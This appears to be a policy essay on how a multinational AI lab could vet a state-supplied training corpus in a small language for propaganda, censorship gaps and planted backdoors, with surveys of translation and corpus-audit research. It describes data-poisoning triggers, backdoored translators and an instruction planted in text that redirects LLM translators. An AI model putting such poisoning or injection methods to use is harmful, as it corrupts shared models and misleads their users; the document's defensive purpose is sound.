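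Independent publishers can also skew a corpus unintentionally. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The most recent jump happened mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. The exact figures depend on the contestable ratings described above, but the 2022 ratings show a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

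### What the censor has taken out

A reviewer could read every document State M supplied and still not know what its censors had removed. Censorship can change a model as much as propaganda does. In the earlier example, 250 documents gave one answer and 750 gave another, so the first had a probability of 25%. If the first is the government's account and a censor deletes 700 of the others, its probability rises to 83% by the same reasoning, even though the government has added nothing and every remaining document may be sincere.

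Software that learned word associations from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, connected ideas such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives than software that learned from the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia did.

Reviewers need something outside the corpus to compare it with if they are to find gaps. Citizen Lab's *Who’s the Boss?* (2013) describes a project that matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Baidu Baike and its rival Hudong to find subjects that the two mainland sites lacked. It warns that censorship is hard to identify this way because users write much of the content, so an article may be missing only because nobody wrote it.

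*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) applied the same idea to models' answers. It prompted models to describe political figures and used checklists of human rights, development goals and crimes to record what they left out. The first two lists came from United Nations documents. A joint lab might agree on these more easily than on a list written by one member. The study covered English, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. A low-resource language like State M's, though, might have no uncensored encyclopedia for comparison, so the lab would have to use foreign newspapers, emigrants' publications and historians' work in other languages.

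Censorship may leave traces in the remaining text. Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, summarizes a 2025 study that trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier labelled Chinese news articles as censored or uncensored with 91% accuracy. It labelled 93% of state-media articles as censored and 87% of the *New York Times*'s Chinese articles as uncensored. These results are encouraging, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognize official style. Training it also required a large body of uncensored text in the same language, and it could not identify which events were missing.

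### Three possible standards

#### Proof of intent

The members could agree to reject text only if reviewers show that somebody planted it to influence the model. Such proof is sometimes possible. Bergmanis and colleagues describe a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, and later investigators concluded that it seemed to be writing mainly for AI training data rather than human readers. But much of the evidence concerned how the network operated and how much it published. State M's corpus would reach the lab as a single delivery, without that kind of background information.

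This standard would catch very little besides careless sabotage. Scripted news would pass, because its purpose is political but usually doesn't involve AI, and so would nearly every omission. Reviewers would also hesitate to use it, since a finding of intent could amount to accusing a member government of sabotage. State M would like this standard best, and its rivals would object that it gives them almost no protection.

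#### Effect on the model

Under an effect standard, the lab would train two test models, one with State M's text and one without, and reject the text if it changed the answers too much in an unwanted direction. The lab would not have to guess at motives. This standard would probably catch scripted news, since 6,400 articles produced a clear shift in the Llama 2 experiment.

However, the lab would need a fair comparison. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, so a shift alone proves little. Waight and colleagues were able to compare scripted articles with unscripted ones on similar topics, of similar length and from the same years. The lab may have no comparable text from anyone but State M.

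Test models would also miss anything the testers failed to ask about, including any backdoor whose trigger they did not know. They are poor at detecting omissions. If neither State M's text nor the rest of the training data mentions a famine, the models trained with and without State M's text will give equally empty answers about it.

The strongest objections might come from small, honest members. A slant influences a model more easily in a smaller language, so an Icelandic library could fail a test that a much more slanted Russian one passed. The members would also have to decide which changes they did not want, which would restart the argument about Crimea.

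#### Departure from an agreed content profile

Third, the members could write a profile in advance of what a balanced contribution should contain. The profile might set a range for the proportions of newspapers, court judgments and schoolbooks, and limit how often the same wording may recur. It might also list events that the text must cover, and require some of that coverage to come from writers who don't work for the government. Reviewers would then compare the corpus with the profile, without having to decide whether each article is propaganda.

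A content profile is the only one of the three standards that deals directly with omission. Checking parts of it also requires no fluent readers, because software can count repeated five-word sequences in almost any written language. But a few poisoned documents would barely change the proportions, and slanted text with varied wording could stay within every limit.

The profile would need careful drafting. A simple limit on state media, for example, would penalize members whose public broadcasters are independent. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, state-media text makes up 7.7% of web pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, about as much as in Belarusian. Most of this text in Nynorsk and Gaelic comes from public broadcasters that State Media Monitor rates as independent, while most of it in Belarusian comes from controlled outlets.

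Adding the other side's articles would not necessarily make the model more accurate either. In the same study, models could consult state-media articles before answering which country a disputed territory belongs to. When the articles came from every country with a claim, the answers varied less between languages than when each language had only one country's articles. However, the English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than in the other settings. Consulting articles is different from training on them, so this result only hints at what a mixed corpus would do.

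State M would complain, with some justification, that foreigners were writing its history syllabus. Other members would also have reasons to resist, because most countries have an episode they would rather leave off the list of required events. The negotiations could easily end with a list that offends nobody, so checking training data against it would catch nothing.

### Three passages from State M

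Three invented passages show how the standards would work in practice.

The first example is a sentence from a newspaper: "In 1994 the Lower Valley rejoined the motherland." A neighbouring member state of the lab calls the same event an invasion. The sentence appears almost word for word in 30,000 articles.

The second is a schoolbook chapter on the 1960s. It describes new dams, rising literacy and larger harvests, and its figures are correct. It does not mention the famine of 1966, and neither does any other schoolbook in the corpus.

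The third is the record of a parliamentary debate about milk prices. A line from a folk song, followed by ten lines of computer code with a security hole, appears between two speeches. The same line and code appear together in 300 other documents.

| Passage | Proof of intent | Effect on the model | Content profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Valley sentence | Passes, unless someone proves that its authors meant to influence the model | Fails if it shifts answers more than comparable text would | Fails the limit on repeated wording |
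| Schoolbook without the famine | Passes | Probably passes | Fails if the famine is on the list |
| Milk debate with song and code | Fails if planting by anyone counts; probably passes if reviewers must prove State M did it | Passes unless testers know the song | Passes unless the profile bars code from debates |

The milk debate is the most dangerous of the three, yet it could pass under every standard. State M could say that a contractor or a hacker inserted the code, and this might be true. The members should therefore add a separate rule for apparent backdoors. If an odd phrase repeatedly comes before the same harmful content, with no innocent explanation, the lab should remove the text whoever put it there. This should be the easiest part of the standard to negotiate, because no member has a legitimate interest in keeping such text.

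For everything else, a content profile seems the best starting point, and the lab could use test models to check whether a departure from it matters. The schoolbook chapter could stay in the corpus, since nothing in it is false. State M would have to supply other writing that covers the famine, or accept that the lab will find some elsewhere.

The Lower Valley sentence should probably stay as well, but in far fewer than 30,000 articles. A model trained without it could not describe what people in State M read about the valley, and would be worse at explaining the dispute. The neighbouring state will not like this, but the same limit would apply to its own newspapers, which have presumably printed the word "invasion" thousands of times.

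## Reading the corpus through machine translation

Whichever standard the members choose, somebody has to find out what State M's documents contain. The six outside readers would need 22 years to read them all, but software can translate them into English quickly and cheaply. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of translating a thousand passages of about 20 words each at around 20 US cents. At that rate, translating State M's 4 billion words would cost about $40,000. Any engineer could then open a document at random and read it, as with English text. How much the engineer would learn depends on how well software translates State M's language, and on what is lost even in a good translation.

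### How well software translates small languages

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far, run by Meta. It describes translation systems for more than 1,600 languages and estimates how many of these the systems can translate from well enough to be useful. An average rating of 2.5 out of 5 means roughly that the translation conveys the core meaning of a sentence in most cases. Meta's earlier system, NLLB-200, reached that level for 221 languages when translating into English, and the two new systems reached it for 416 and 440.

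However, all three systems reached a "good" average of 3.5 for only about 130 languages, so most of the progress has been in turning useless translations into passable ones. A reviewer can tell a court judgment from a debate about milk prices with a passable translation, but needs a good one to tell "rejoined" from "annexed".

The language counts are estimates, since nobody rated translations from so many languages by hand. The team machine-translated part of the Bible, scored the results with software, and used the scores to estimate how people would rate the translations. The translation systems had trained on other parts of the Bible, so they may do worse on newspapers.

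People rated translations for 57 combinations of source and target language. The average score rose from 2.67 for the strongest earlier systems to 3.38 for the new one. State M's case most resembles the 15 combinations that involved translating from a language with little translated text into one with much more, where the average rose from 2.69 to 3.26. Both of the new system's averages are below 4, which Alastruey and colleagues consider a really good score.

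Reviewers have an advantage over most users of translation software because they only need to read the small language, and software translates out of small languages better than into them. The strongest earlier systems averaged 2.69 when translating out of small languages into larger ones, but only 1.61 in the other direction. The new system narrowed the gap, averaging 3.26 out of small languages and 2.99 into them.

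The best general-purpose AI models also translate well between languages with plenty of text, but much less reliably when a language has little. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent English texts through a chain of four other languages and back into English, then had an AI judge compare the result with the original. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time when all four languages had plenty of text, but 59.2% of the time on two chains that included languages such as Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. The next-best model passed 32.0% of the time on those two chains.

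This test understates how well the models read Quechua, because a text can also fail when the model writes it. If the failures were spread evenly over the five translations in a chain, Gemini would have got each one right about 90% of the time. The failures were probably uneven, since the chains also included Spanish and Arabic.

Translation quality depends on the type of text as well as the language. Across all the models, informal text passed only 30.8% of the time, against 52.6% for the whole test. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models preserved the meaning of medical text as well in low-resource languages as in others. State M's health leaflets may therefore keep their meaning in translation. Readers' comments probably won't, and they are one of the easier places for an outsider to plant text.

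### Translating first or reading the original

The lab could have a model read a document in State M's language and answer questions about it in English, instead of translating the document. Researchers disagree about which works better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), models checked claims against evidence in several languages. A Llama model got 17.9% right in Romanian and 50.5% after machine translation into English. In Greek, translation raised its accuracy from 24.7% to 64.2%. A Qwen model gained much less, going from 34.2% to 42.6% in Romanian. Even after translation, Llama did far worse on the Romanian material than on English originals, where it got 80% right.

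*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found the opposite for GPT and Gemini models, which answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. One likely reason is that these models already read the languages well, so translation helped them too little to make up for the errors it introduced. The two studies also used different tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

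The two methods may also be more alike than they appear. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites research showing that models often process other languages through English-like internal patterns and tend to drift into English in their written reasoning. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English, but translation mistakes caused a substantial share of their wrong answers. A model that reads the original may therefore still be translating it, without producing a translation that anyone can check.

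Most models will be poor at State M's language, so the lab should probably make a written translation the main record and use a direct reading of the original as a second opinion. The AI agents that search the corpus could do the direct reading. If the two differ on what a document says, an outside reader should look at it.

### What translation loses

The *Last Translation Benchmark* is a good guide to what machine translation still gets wrong. Volunteers chose its 3,456 short passages, in 109 languages, because translation software failed on them. Of these, 73% are for translation into English. The organisers accepted a passage only if at least eight of ten systems got it wrong. On a selection of the hardest passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 42% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 32% and Google Translate 2%. Newer models will probably do better, and the scores are weak evidence of how well systems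 translate ordinary text because the test is hard by design. The most common difficulties were metaphors, cultural references and words with several meanings.

#### Allusion and wordplay

In one passage, the lights go out, a team misses its deadline and its clients are furious. The writer sums this up with a Greek idiom that literally means "go cry, Charalambos" and is used when everything has gone wrong. One system translated this as "It's all over, Charalampos", which could lead a reviewer to mistake Charalampos for a real person and try to find him.

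Some meaning has no English equivalent, so better translation software will not solve every case. For *MultiNRC* (2025), human annotators translated reasoning questions from other languages into English. The English version leaves out riddles and wordplay because the annotators could not translate them reliably.

Political allusions such as "May 35th" are more troubling, because a reviewer who reads a correct translation still has no reason to flag them. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. A Swahili specialist recalled that people spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"). By the 2022 election they had switched to "sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"), the title of a popular song.

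#### Dialect and mixed languages

Translation software may also be based on an old or foreign version of the language. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours outdated forms of Sheng, a blend of Swahili and English. Tanzanian researchers complained that it favours Kenyan Sheng over their own standard Swahili. Quechua specialists said that technology companies rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts.

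Some text may never reach the translator. The experts reported that tools for collecting web text often mistake mixed-language text in Latin letters for English. A lab that sorted State M's documents by language and translated only those labelled as State M's language could miss such text. The interviews did not measure how often such mistakes occur.

#### Spelling and odd characters

A machine translator tends to correct whatever looks like a mistake. In one Czech passage, somebody disappears with a "frnk", a sound like "whoosh". The model Gemma 4 treated the word as a misspelling of the name Frank.

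Machine translation could hide a backdoor from a reviewer. In the rewriting experiment by Graf and colleagues, a paraphrase usually removed the trigger but kept the unsafe answer. If translation has a similar effect, the reviewer could read an English document without the trigger while the shared model trains on the original, which still contains it.

Another weakness of general-purpose models as translators is that they may follow instructions in the text. One English passage in the benchmark, meant for translation into French, begins with a bracketed note that gives the target language as Japanese. Most of the language models translated the passage into Japanese. Google Translate, which usually did much worse, translated both the note and the passage into French. A hostile contributor could include such notes to mislead the lab's translator, which is a good reason to keep using a dedicated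 translation system even when its English is clumsier.

### Hidden complaints in restaurant reviews

People sometimes disguise their meaning with no government involved. Chinese-speaking customers have reviewed American businesses on Google Maps in wording that looks harmless or merely strange to outsiders. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected these reviews in a dataset called CodedLang, described in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*.

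The phrase in the title is a Mandarin pun. "Not tasty" is *bu hao chi*, which sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao chi* can mean "newspaper eat". The warning about the food looks like nonsense to anyone who doesn't know the joke. Other reviewers replaced words with emoji, or split one character into two that together look like it. Google Translate failed to recover the hidden meaning in the examples the team shows.

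The dataset has 7,744 reviews, and 900 of them contain some kind of code. Of the 184 different coded expressions, 111 appear only once, so a list of known codes would miss many new ones. Some expressions don't hide complaints. The most common one, for example, is a playful spelling of a grammatical word.

The team asked five models whether each review contained coded language, giving them a definition and examples. Recall is the share of coded reviews that a model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, 0.92, with a precision of 0.67. Its precision would probably be lower on ordinary reviews, where coded language is rarer. Almost 12% of the reviews in the test dataset were coded, but when the team read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, they found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%.

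To see what this does to precision, start with Gemini's false alarms. At a recall of 0.92, it flagged 828 of the 900 coded reviews. If those made up 67% of its flags, it also flagged about 408 of the 6,844 uncoded reviews, or 6%. For recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *π* of reviews that really are coded,

share of flags that are right = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Out of 10,000 ordinary reviews, 35 would be coded. Gemini would flag about 32 of those, but also about 594 of the other 9,965, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. The last two columns of the table give the same calculation for all five models.

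| Model | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarms | Flags that would be right at 0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 6.0% | 1 in 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 4.7% | 1 in 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 3.1% | 1 in 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.4% | 1 in 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 16.6% | 1 in 71 |

These false-alarm rates assume that the team tested the models on the whole dataset. This is probably right, because Wan and colleagues do not describe a separate test set and their counts of each type of code fit all 900 coded reviews. The rates may still be too high for ordinary text. About 1,500 of the uncoded reviews were in the dataset only because they had looked suspicious, for example because they contained a word sometimes used as code. The models are also fairly small or old by now. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, three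 in four of Gemini's flags would be wrong.

At a rate of 6%, the same screening would flag about 600,000 of State M's 10 million documents. The six outside readers would need about 16 months to read them, compared with 22 years for the whole corpus. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents and the model caught 92% of them, about one in 2,600 flagged documents would be poisoned.

The readers need to recognise only one instance of a backdoor, which has to appear many times to work. If they took the flagged documents in random order, they could expect to reach the first poisoned one after about 70 hours of reading, or less than two days for six people. A search for the same phrase would then find the rest. This assumes that a model would spot a planted trigger as easily as a coded complaint, which nobody has tested. The model might miss a trigger that isn't in code, such as a line from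 a folk song.

Once somebody notices an odd phrase, it helps to collect other documents that use it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model to define slang from two extremist forums. For one forum, 44.7% of its definitions were right when it saw only the word, and 90.3% when it also had instructions and ten posts containing the word. The posts were mostly in English, so a language barrier did not cause the difficulty. If faulty code always follows a certain line from a folk song, ten documents containing that line would show the pattern, though they would not explain what the line means.

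### When the translator learned from State M

Developers train translation software for a small language on whatever text is available. Alastruey and colleagues collected web pages in more than 2,000 languages for their translation systems, taking up to 50,000 documents in each. State media fill much of the web in Uyghur. If the same is true of State M's language, a lab may be translating State M's newspapers with software trained on those newspapers.

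Machine translation can mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. Suppose State M's usual word for what happened in the Lower Valley literally means "seizing back", but the foreign ministry's English website always translates it as "reunification". A machine translator trained on the website might do the same. The reviewers would then be judging the newspapers' tone by the ministry's wording, and would find it quite mild.

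Someone could also tamper with the translator. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) poisoned less than 0.01% of the data for a language pair with little text. This altered about 20% of the targeted translations in a different pair, which had much more text and no poisoned data. The usual quality scores mostly stayed the same, so routine testing would not have revealed the change.

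The system that Wang and colleagues attacked was small and covered only six languages, so the result may not hold for current translators. The evidence from general language models conflicts, since Li and colleagues could not repeat earlier findings of transfer between languages. It is safest to assume that a translator can be poisoned through any language it was trained on.

The lab may also create this problem itself by training the translator on State M's contribution. This would be an obvious way to improve the translations, since the contribution could easily be the largest collection of text in the language. The lab should not do it before the review is over, because anything planted in the corpus could then affect the translator meant to reveal it.

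### Checking the translator

#### Two independent translators

The lab should translate the corpus with two systems and compare the results. If each system fails to convey the meaning of 10% of loaded passages and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only 1%. If both were trained on text from the same ministry website, the overlap could be close to 10%.

Translation systems with different names may not be independent. Meta's two new systems share most of their training data, and both build on Llama 3. The medical study found that its four leading models performed almost equally well, and suggests shared training approaches as one possible reason. The lab would need to ask each developer where its text in State M's language came from, and some developers will not say.

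An ideal pair would combine a general-purpose model with a dedicated translation system that does not follow instructions. At least one would be trained mainly on text produced outside State M, such as emigrants' publications and foreign broadcasts. There may not be enough of this text to train a good translator for a low-resource language, but even a mediocre one could be useful if it had not learned to call the seizure of the valley a reunification.

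Anyone who reads English can compare two English translations, and so can software. Most disagreements will be ordinary mistakes, and there will be far too many for six people to resolve. The six should start with disagreements in passages on politically sensitive subjects, and with words that the two systems repeatedly translate differently.

#### Keeping the originals

Each translated sentence should link to the original so that an outside reader can check it in seconds. Some checks should use only the original, and these don't require knowing what the words mean. Software can search for invisible characters, passages in an unexpected language or alphabet, and unusual phrases that keep appearing before the same text. A search for repeated text would find the folk song and its code in 301 documents even if both translators had left the song out. Whether to train the shared model on the translations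 instead of the originals is a separate decision.

#### Spot checks by outside readers

Outside readers should compare a random sample of translations with the originals. If they check 300 passages and find no serious error, the lab can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passages contain one, because at an error rate of 1% the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This would give the lab a fair idea of the translator's general quality, but it would be very unlikely to expose a translator poisoned to mistranslate one politician's name. The readers should therefore also check a separate sample of passages about sensitive people and events.

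Readers will not always agree about translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement about them among both human annotators and AI models. Each passage should therefore have at least two readers, who discuss any differences.

AI models cannot simply take over this job. When Zouhar and colleagues asked six models to grade translations of their hard passages, all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones, even though more than half of Gemini's were wrong. The models were much more reliable when they had a written rule to check, such as "the translation must convey that this is a disaster".

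Showing the translation models the rules before they translated also helped, raising the average success rate across the models tested from 7.3% to 89.8%. Rules that the models wrote themselves raised it only to 13.0%. The models could usually handle a difficulty once someone had pointed it out, but they rarely identified one on their own.

The six outside readers could therefore help more by writing rules than by reading documents. They could list the nicknames, disputed place names, loaded words and songs that a translator is likely to miss, and explain what each one implies. The gain would be smaller than in the benchmark, where each rule was written for a single passage and sometimes revealed the answer. The readers could also supply good sample translations. Alastruey and colleagues gave their system relevant examples as it translated into English from 20 of the hardest languages, which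 raised its score from 30 to 36 on a 100-point measure of similarity to a human translation.

State M could produce a much longer list of this kind, and the lab should accept it if offered. But the lab should keep State M's entries separate from the outside readers' and compare the two where they overlap, because State M's list might also translate the word for the Lower Valley as "reunification".

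## Dividing the reading between AI agents and fluent speakers

Even with a good translator, somebody has to judge the text, and the earlier estimate that six outside readers would need 22 years was optimistic. It assumed they would read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Adults read ordinary non-fiction at about 240 words a minute and slow down when the text is difficult, so 200 is more realistic for someone who has to judge what they read. At that speed, 4 billion words take about 333,000 hours. If each person reads for 1,600 hours a year, that is 208 person-years, or almost 35 years for six people.

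Hiring more readers may be hard at any price. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a collection of speech recordings in many languages, used an online hiring platform to find two fluent people per language to check its transcripts. No fluent speakers were available on the platform for the languages with the fewest resources.

Software will therefore have to choose almost everything the six readers see. The lab needs to know how well the software can do this, and which checks it can give to staff who do not read the language.

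### An AI agent searches Slovak web text

The closest trial of this arrangement used Slovak, which has about five million speakers. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training models. That part has 26.5 million documents and about three times as many words as State M's contribution.

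The agent was a Claude model with eleven search and counting tools. It could run unlimited counts on document metadata, such as web addresses and dates, but could read at most 300 documents per run. The team asked it to look for systematic defects but did not name any.

In one run, the agent counted documents in various ways and found that a great many came from oddly named sites on a free hosting service. It read some of them and wrote a rule to select every document from that service. The rule selected 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus. The agent then read a further sample to see what the rule had selected by mistake, and saved the rule as a test that anyone could rerun. The documents belonged to a content farm, a network of sites that publish machine-made pages to attract search traffic. FineWeb2's filters had let them through because they looked like Slovak and were not copies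 of one another.

A native speaker then checked the agent's findings. The team drew 25 documents for each finding, mixed them with documents from other sources, and hid the web addresses and the reason for choosing each one. The speaker labelled 255 of the 358 documents for language and usefulness.

Three runs produced seven different findings, and the labels supported six. In those six, between 53% and 100% of the labelled documents were defective, compared with 8% of documents drawn at random. The six covered the content farm, pornographic spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84, and the finished rules could check the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds. Having the same model classify every document would have cost about $90,000, even using only the first 400 characters of each.

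#### Simple samples did as well

The team also tried a simpler method, in which they chose 300 documents by a fixed rule and gave them to the same model without any tools. For each method, the table shows how many of the resulting selection rules the speaker's labels supported.

| Method | Documents read | Supported rules | Kinds of defect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | 2 | $2.21 |
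| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | 3 | $2.45 |
| Random sample | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Documents least certain to be Slovak | 300 | 4 | 3 | $1.03 |
| Documents on which language detectors disagreed | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Documents with the most near-copies | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.06 |

The best sample produced more supported rules than any agent run, at less than half the cost. Šuppa and colleagues also concede that some simple signal would have led to each defect the agent confirmed. The agent's advantage was measuring each defect across the whole corpus. A joint lab would need those measurements, because State M will want to know exactly which documents the lab objects to and how many.

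No method found everything. All three agent runs found the content farm and some pornographic spam, but one missed the Czech text. The samples led to two defects that the agent missed, including a network of only 1,717 pornographic pages. The agent also confirmed a larger group of pornographic spam that the samples had not confirmed. At these prices, a lab could run dozens of agents and every simple sample it could think of.

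A more serious limitation is that the labels measure only the rules' precision, not how many defective documents the rules missed. There are also only 12 to 21 labels per finding, and one person made all of them.

State M's corpus would be harder to search for at least two reasons. First, all seven of the agent's rules relied on information about the documents rather than on their text. The lab can ask for each document's publisher, date and web address, but State M would be supplying that information itself. Second, the planted material could be much rarer. The smallest of the agent's supported findings covered 0.12% of the corpus it searched, while 250 poisoned documents would be 0.0025% of State M's. A random sample of 300 documents would have less than a 1% chance of including a poisoned one.

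The agents should search each publisher and each year separately, because suspect documents may be concentrated in one of them. The Slovak content farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the pages collected in one crawl in early 2023. If someone had put all 250 poisoned documents into a set of 5,000 parliamentary debates, they would be one in 20 of that set.

#### The finding that the speaker did not support

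The seventh finding concerned 73,835 documents, mostly health articles, on hundreds of apparently unrelated websites. The agent found near-identical articles on dozens of these sites, with Russian words in their web addresses. It concluded that someone had machine-translated a set of Russian articles and spread them across the web. The speaker judged only one of the 14 labelled documents defective.

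The agent may still have been right. The speaker saw fluent Slovak text without the web addresses, and under the instructions a decent translation counted as good text. Nobody could have discovered the network by reading one article at a time.

A joint lab should take this kind of finding seriously, because a deliberate campaign might also consist of fluent articles from many apparently independent sources. The lab's readers should first judge the documents without knowing why the agent chose them, as the Slovak speaker did, so that the agent's theory does not influence their judgment. They should then look at the agent's evidence and judge the documents as a group.

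### Ordinary noise gives poison somewhere to hide

The Slovak corpus had already been through several filters, and many low-resource corpora are in much worse condition. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker of Lombard, a language with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and Switzerland, checked 100 random examples from each of several collections. NLLB has 8.7 million Lombard sentences paired with English translations, but 99% of the sampled pairs were unusable. In HPLT, a collection of web text, 87% of the sample was unusable, mostly because it was in another language, such as Romansh or Piedmontese. In a third collection, 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations.

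Lombard is an extreme case because it has no agreed spelling and people speak it more than they write it, but other languages have similar problems. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) found that only 42.2% of the documents in the Yiddish part of a widely used corpus were genuine Yiddish of good quality. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found that 17% of the documents in a supposedly clean Somali corpus were exact copies of others, and 56% had garbled characters that software could repair.

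Noise makes planted text harder to find because many innocent documents also look strange. If State M planted 250 documents and 1% of its corpus looked strange for innocent reasons, about one in 400 strange documents would be planted. If 40% looked strange, the figure would be one in 16,000. State M could also blame a scanning error for the folk song and code in its milk debate, which would be hard to dispute in a corpus full of scanning errors.

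Duplicates and garbled characters also interfere with the two searches that need no knowledge of the language, those for repeated passages and odd characters. The lab should therefore clean the text before the agents search it, but keep the originals and record how many copies of each passage it removed, because repetition can be evidence. The sentence about the Lower Valley, for example, matters mainly because it appears in 30,000 articles.

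State M's corpus may be cleaner than any of these, since newspapers and court judgments come from editors and clerks rather than web crawlers. Signoroni and Rychlý found that 72% to 100% of the examples in the hand-assembled collections were usable. If State M's text turned out to be as noisy as a web crawl, the lab could reasonably send it back for cleaning before asking its readers to look at it.

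### What people can check without knowing the language

Much of the work of finding noise does not require a fluent speaker. For the audit *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora by labelling up to 100 lines from each. When none of the volunteers spoke a language, they used dictionaries and web searches to make educated guesses. They found that 15 of the corpora had no usable text, and that less than half of the text was usable in 87.

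To check the guesses, the team had non-speakers repeat some of the fluent speakers' work. For text in a single language, their labels matched the speakers' 98% of the time. For sentences paired with translations, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a pair was acceptable, and 66% of the time when they also had to say what was wrong with it. Agreement on whether a pair was acceptable ranged from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara.

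The high score for single-language text is less impressive than it looks, because the volunteers were mainly deciding whether a line was language at all and whether it was the right language, which doesn't require understanding the line.

Non-speakers can usually recognize menus, broken characters, text in the wrong alphabet, repeated boilerplate, and numbers that differ between a sentence and its translation. They can often identify text in the wrong language by searching the web for a sentence and looking at the page it came from. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the "Hawaiian" in one corpus was Twi, a language of Ghana. Reviewers for *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of minority languages, looked for clues such as country flags and contact addresses but still could not identify some languages. These methods work less well for documents that are not on the web, which might include many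 of State M's court files and schoolbooks.

Closely related languages are harder to tell apart. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 languages and found that most of the supposedly Bosnian text was Serbian. A non-speaker would probably have missed the error.

Well-formed text with the wrong meaning is even harder to detect. One faulty translation pair in the 2021 audit matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A non-speaker could notice the different names, but if the Dutch sentence had stood alone and named the wrong person, it would have looked normal to them.

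A non-speaker can therefore judge the tone of State M's newspapers, or recognize an allusion in them, only through a translation that may have lost both. Non-speakers are also slow to check well-formed text. A native English speaker checked 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes, while volunteers checking well-formed text in an unfamiliar language took up to two hours. The lab should have its other staff sort out garbage and wrong-language pages, and leave fluent prose to the agents and the six readers.

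Fluent speakers have limits too. Two Czech speakers labelled text for HPLT, and one marked 34% of it as unnatural while the other marked 1%. Speakers could also easily disagree about whether an article is slanted, so any question of that kind needs at least two readers.

### Accidental defects and hidden ones

The Slovak and Lombard audits, like the one by Kreutzer and colleagues, looked for accidental defects or search-engine spam, which nobody had designed to get past the auditors. A state that wanted to poison a shared model would know roughly how the lab checks text and could test its material against similar agents first. The Slovak results therefore give little idea of how often an agent would catch poisoning that a state had tried to hide.

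*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a test in which an AI agent examined post-training data designed to make a model unsafe without any single example looking harmful. With all its tools, which included questioning the model before and after training, the agent caught the harmful training in 56.2% of audits, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could only view examples from the data, it caught 23.1%. The second figure better matches the situation of a lab checking a corpus before training on it.

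Two of the team's methods raised the detection rate. In the first, other models summarized every part of the data, then summarized the summaries. This led the agent to a small harmful portion, 1% of one dataset, that it usually missed when it looked at individual examples. In the second, a further agent received the reports of ten separate audits. With tools for viewing examples and questioning the models, this method raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms.

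A joint lab could use both methods. However, 1% of State M's corpus would be 100,000 documents, and a summary might easily leave out something that appears in only 250. Summaries are probably better for finding a slant, which affects many documents in the same direction.

The agent also gave high risk scores to some models trained on harmless data, occasionally with good reason. A model trained on innocent text in Kashmiri, a low-resource language, sometimes answered dangerous requests that it should have refused. If a test model trained on State M's text did the same, the lab could not conclude from this that State M had planted anything.

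### A reading plan for State M

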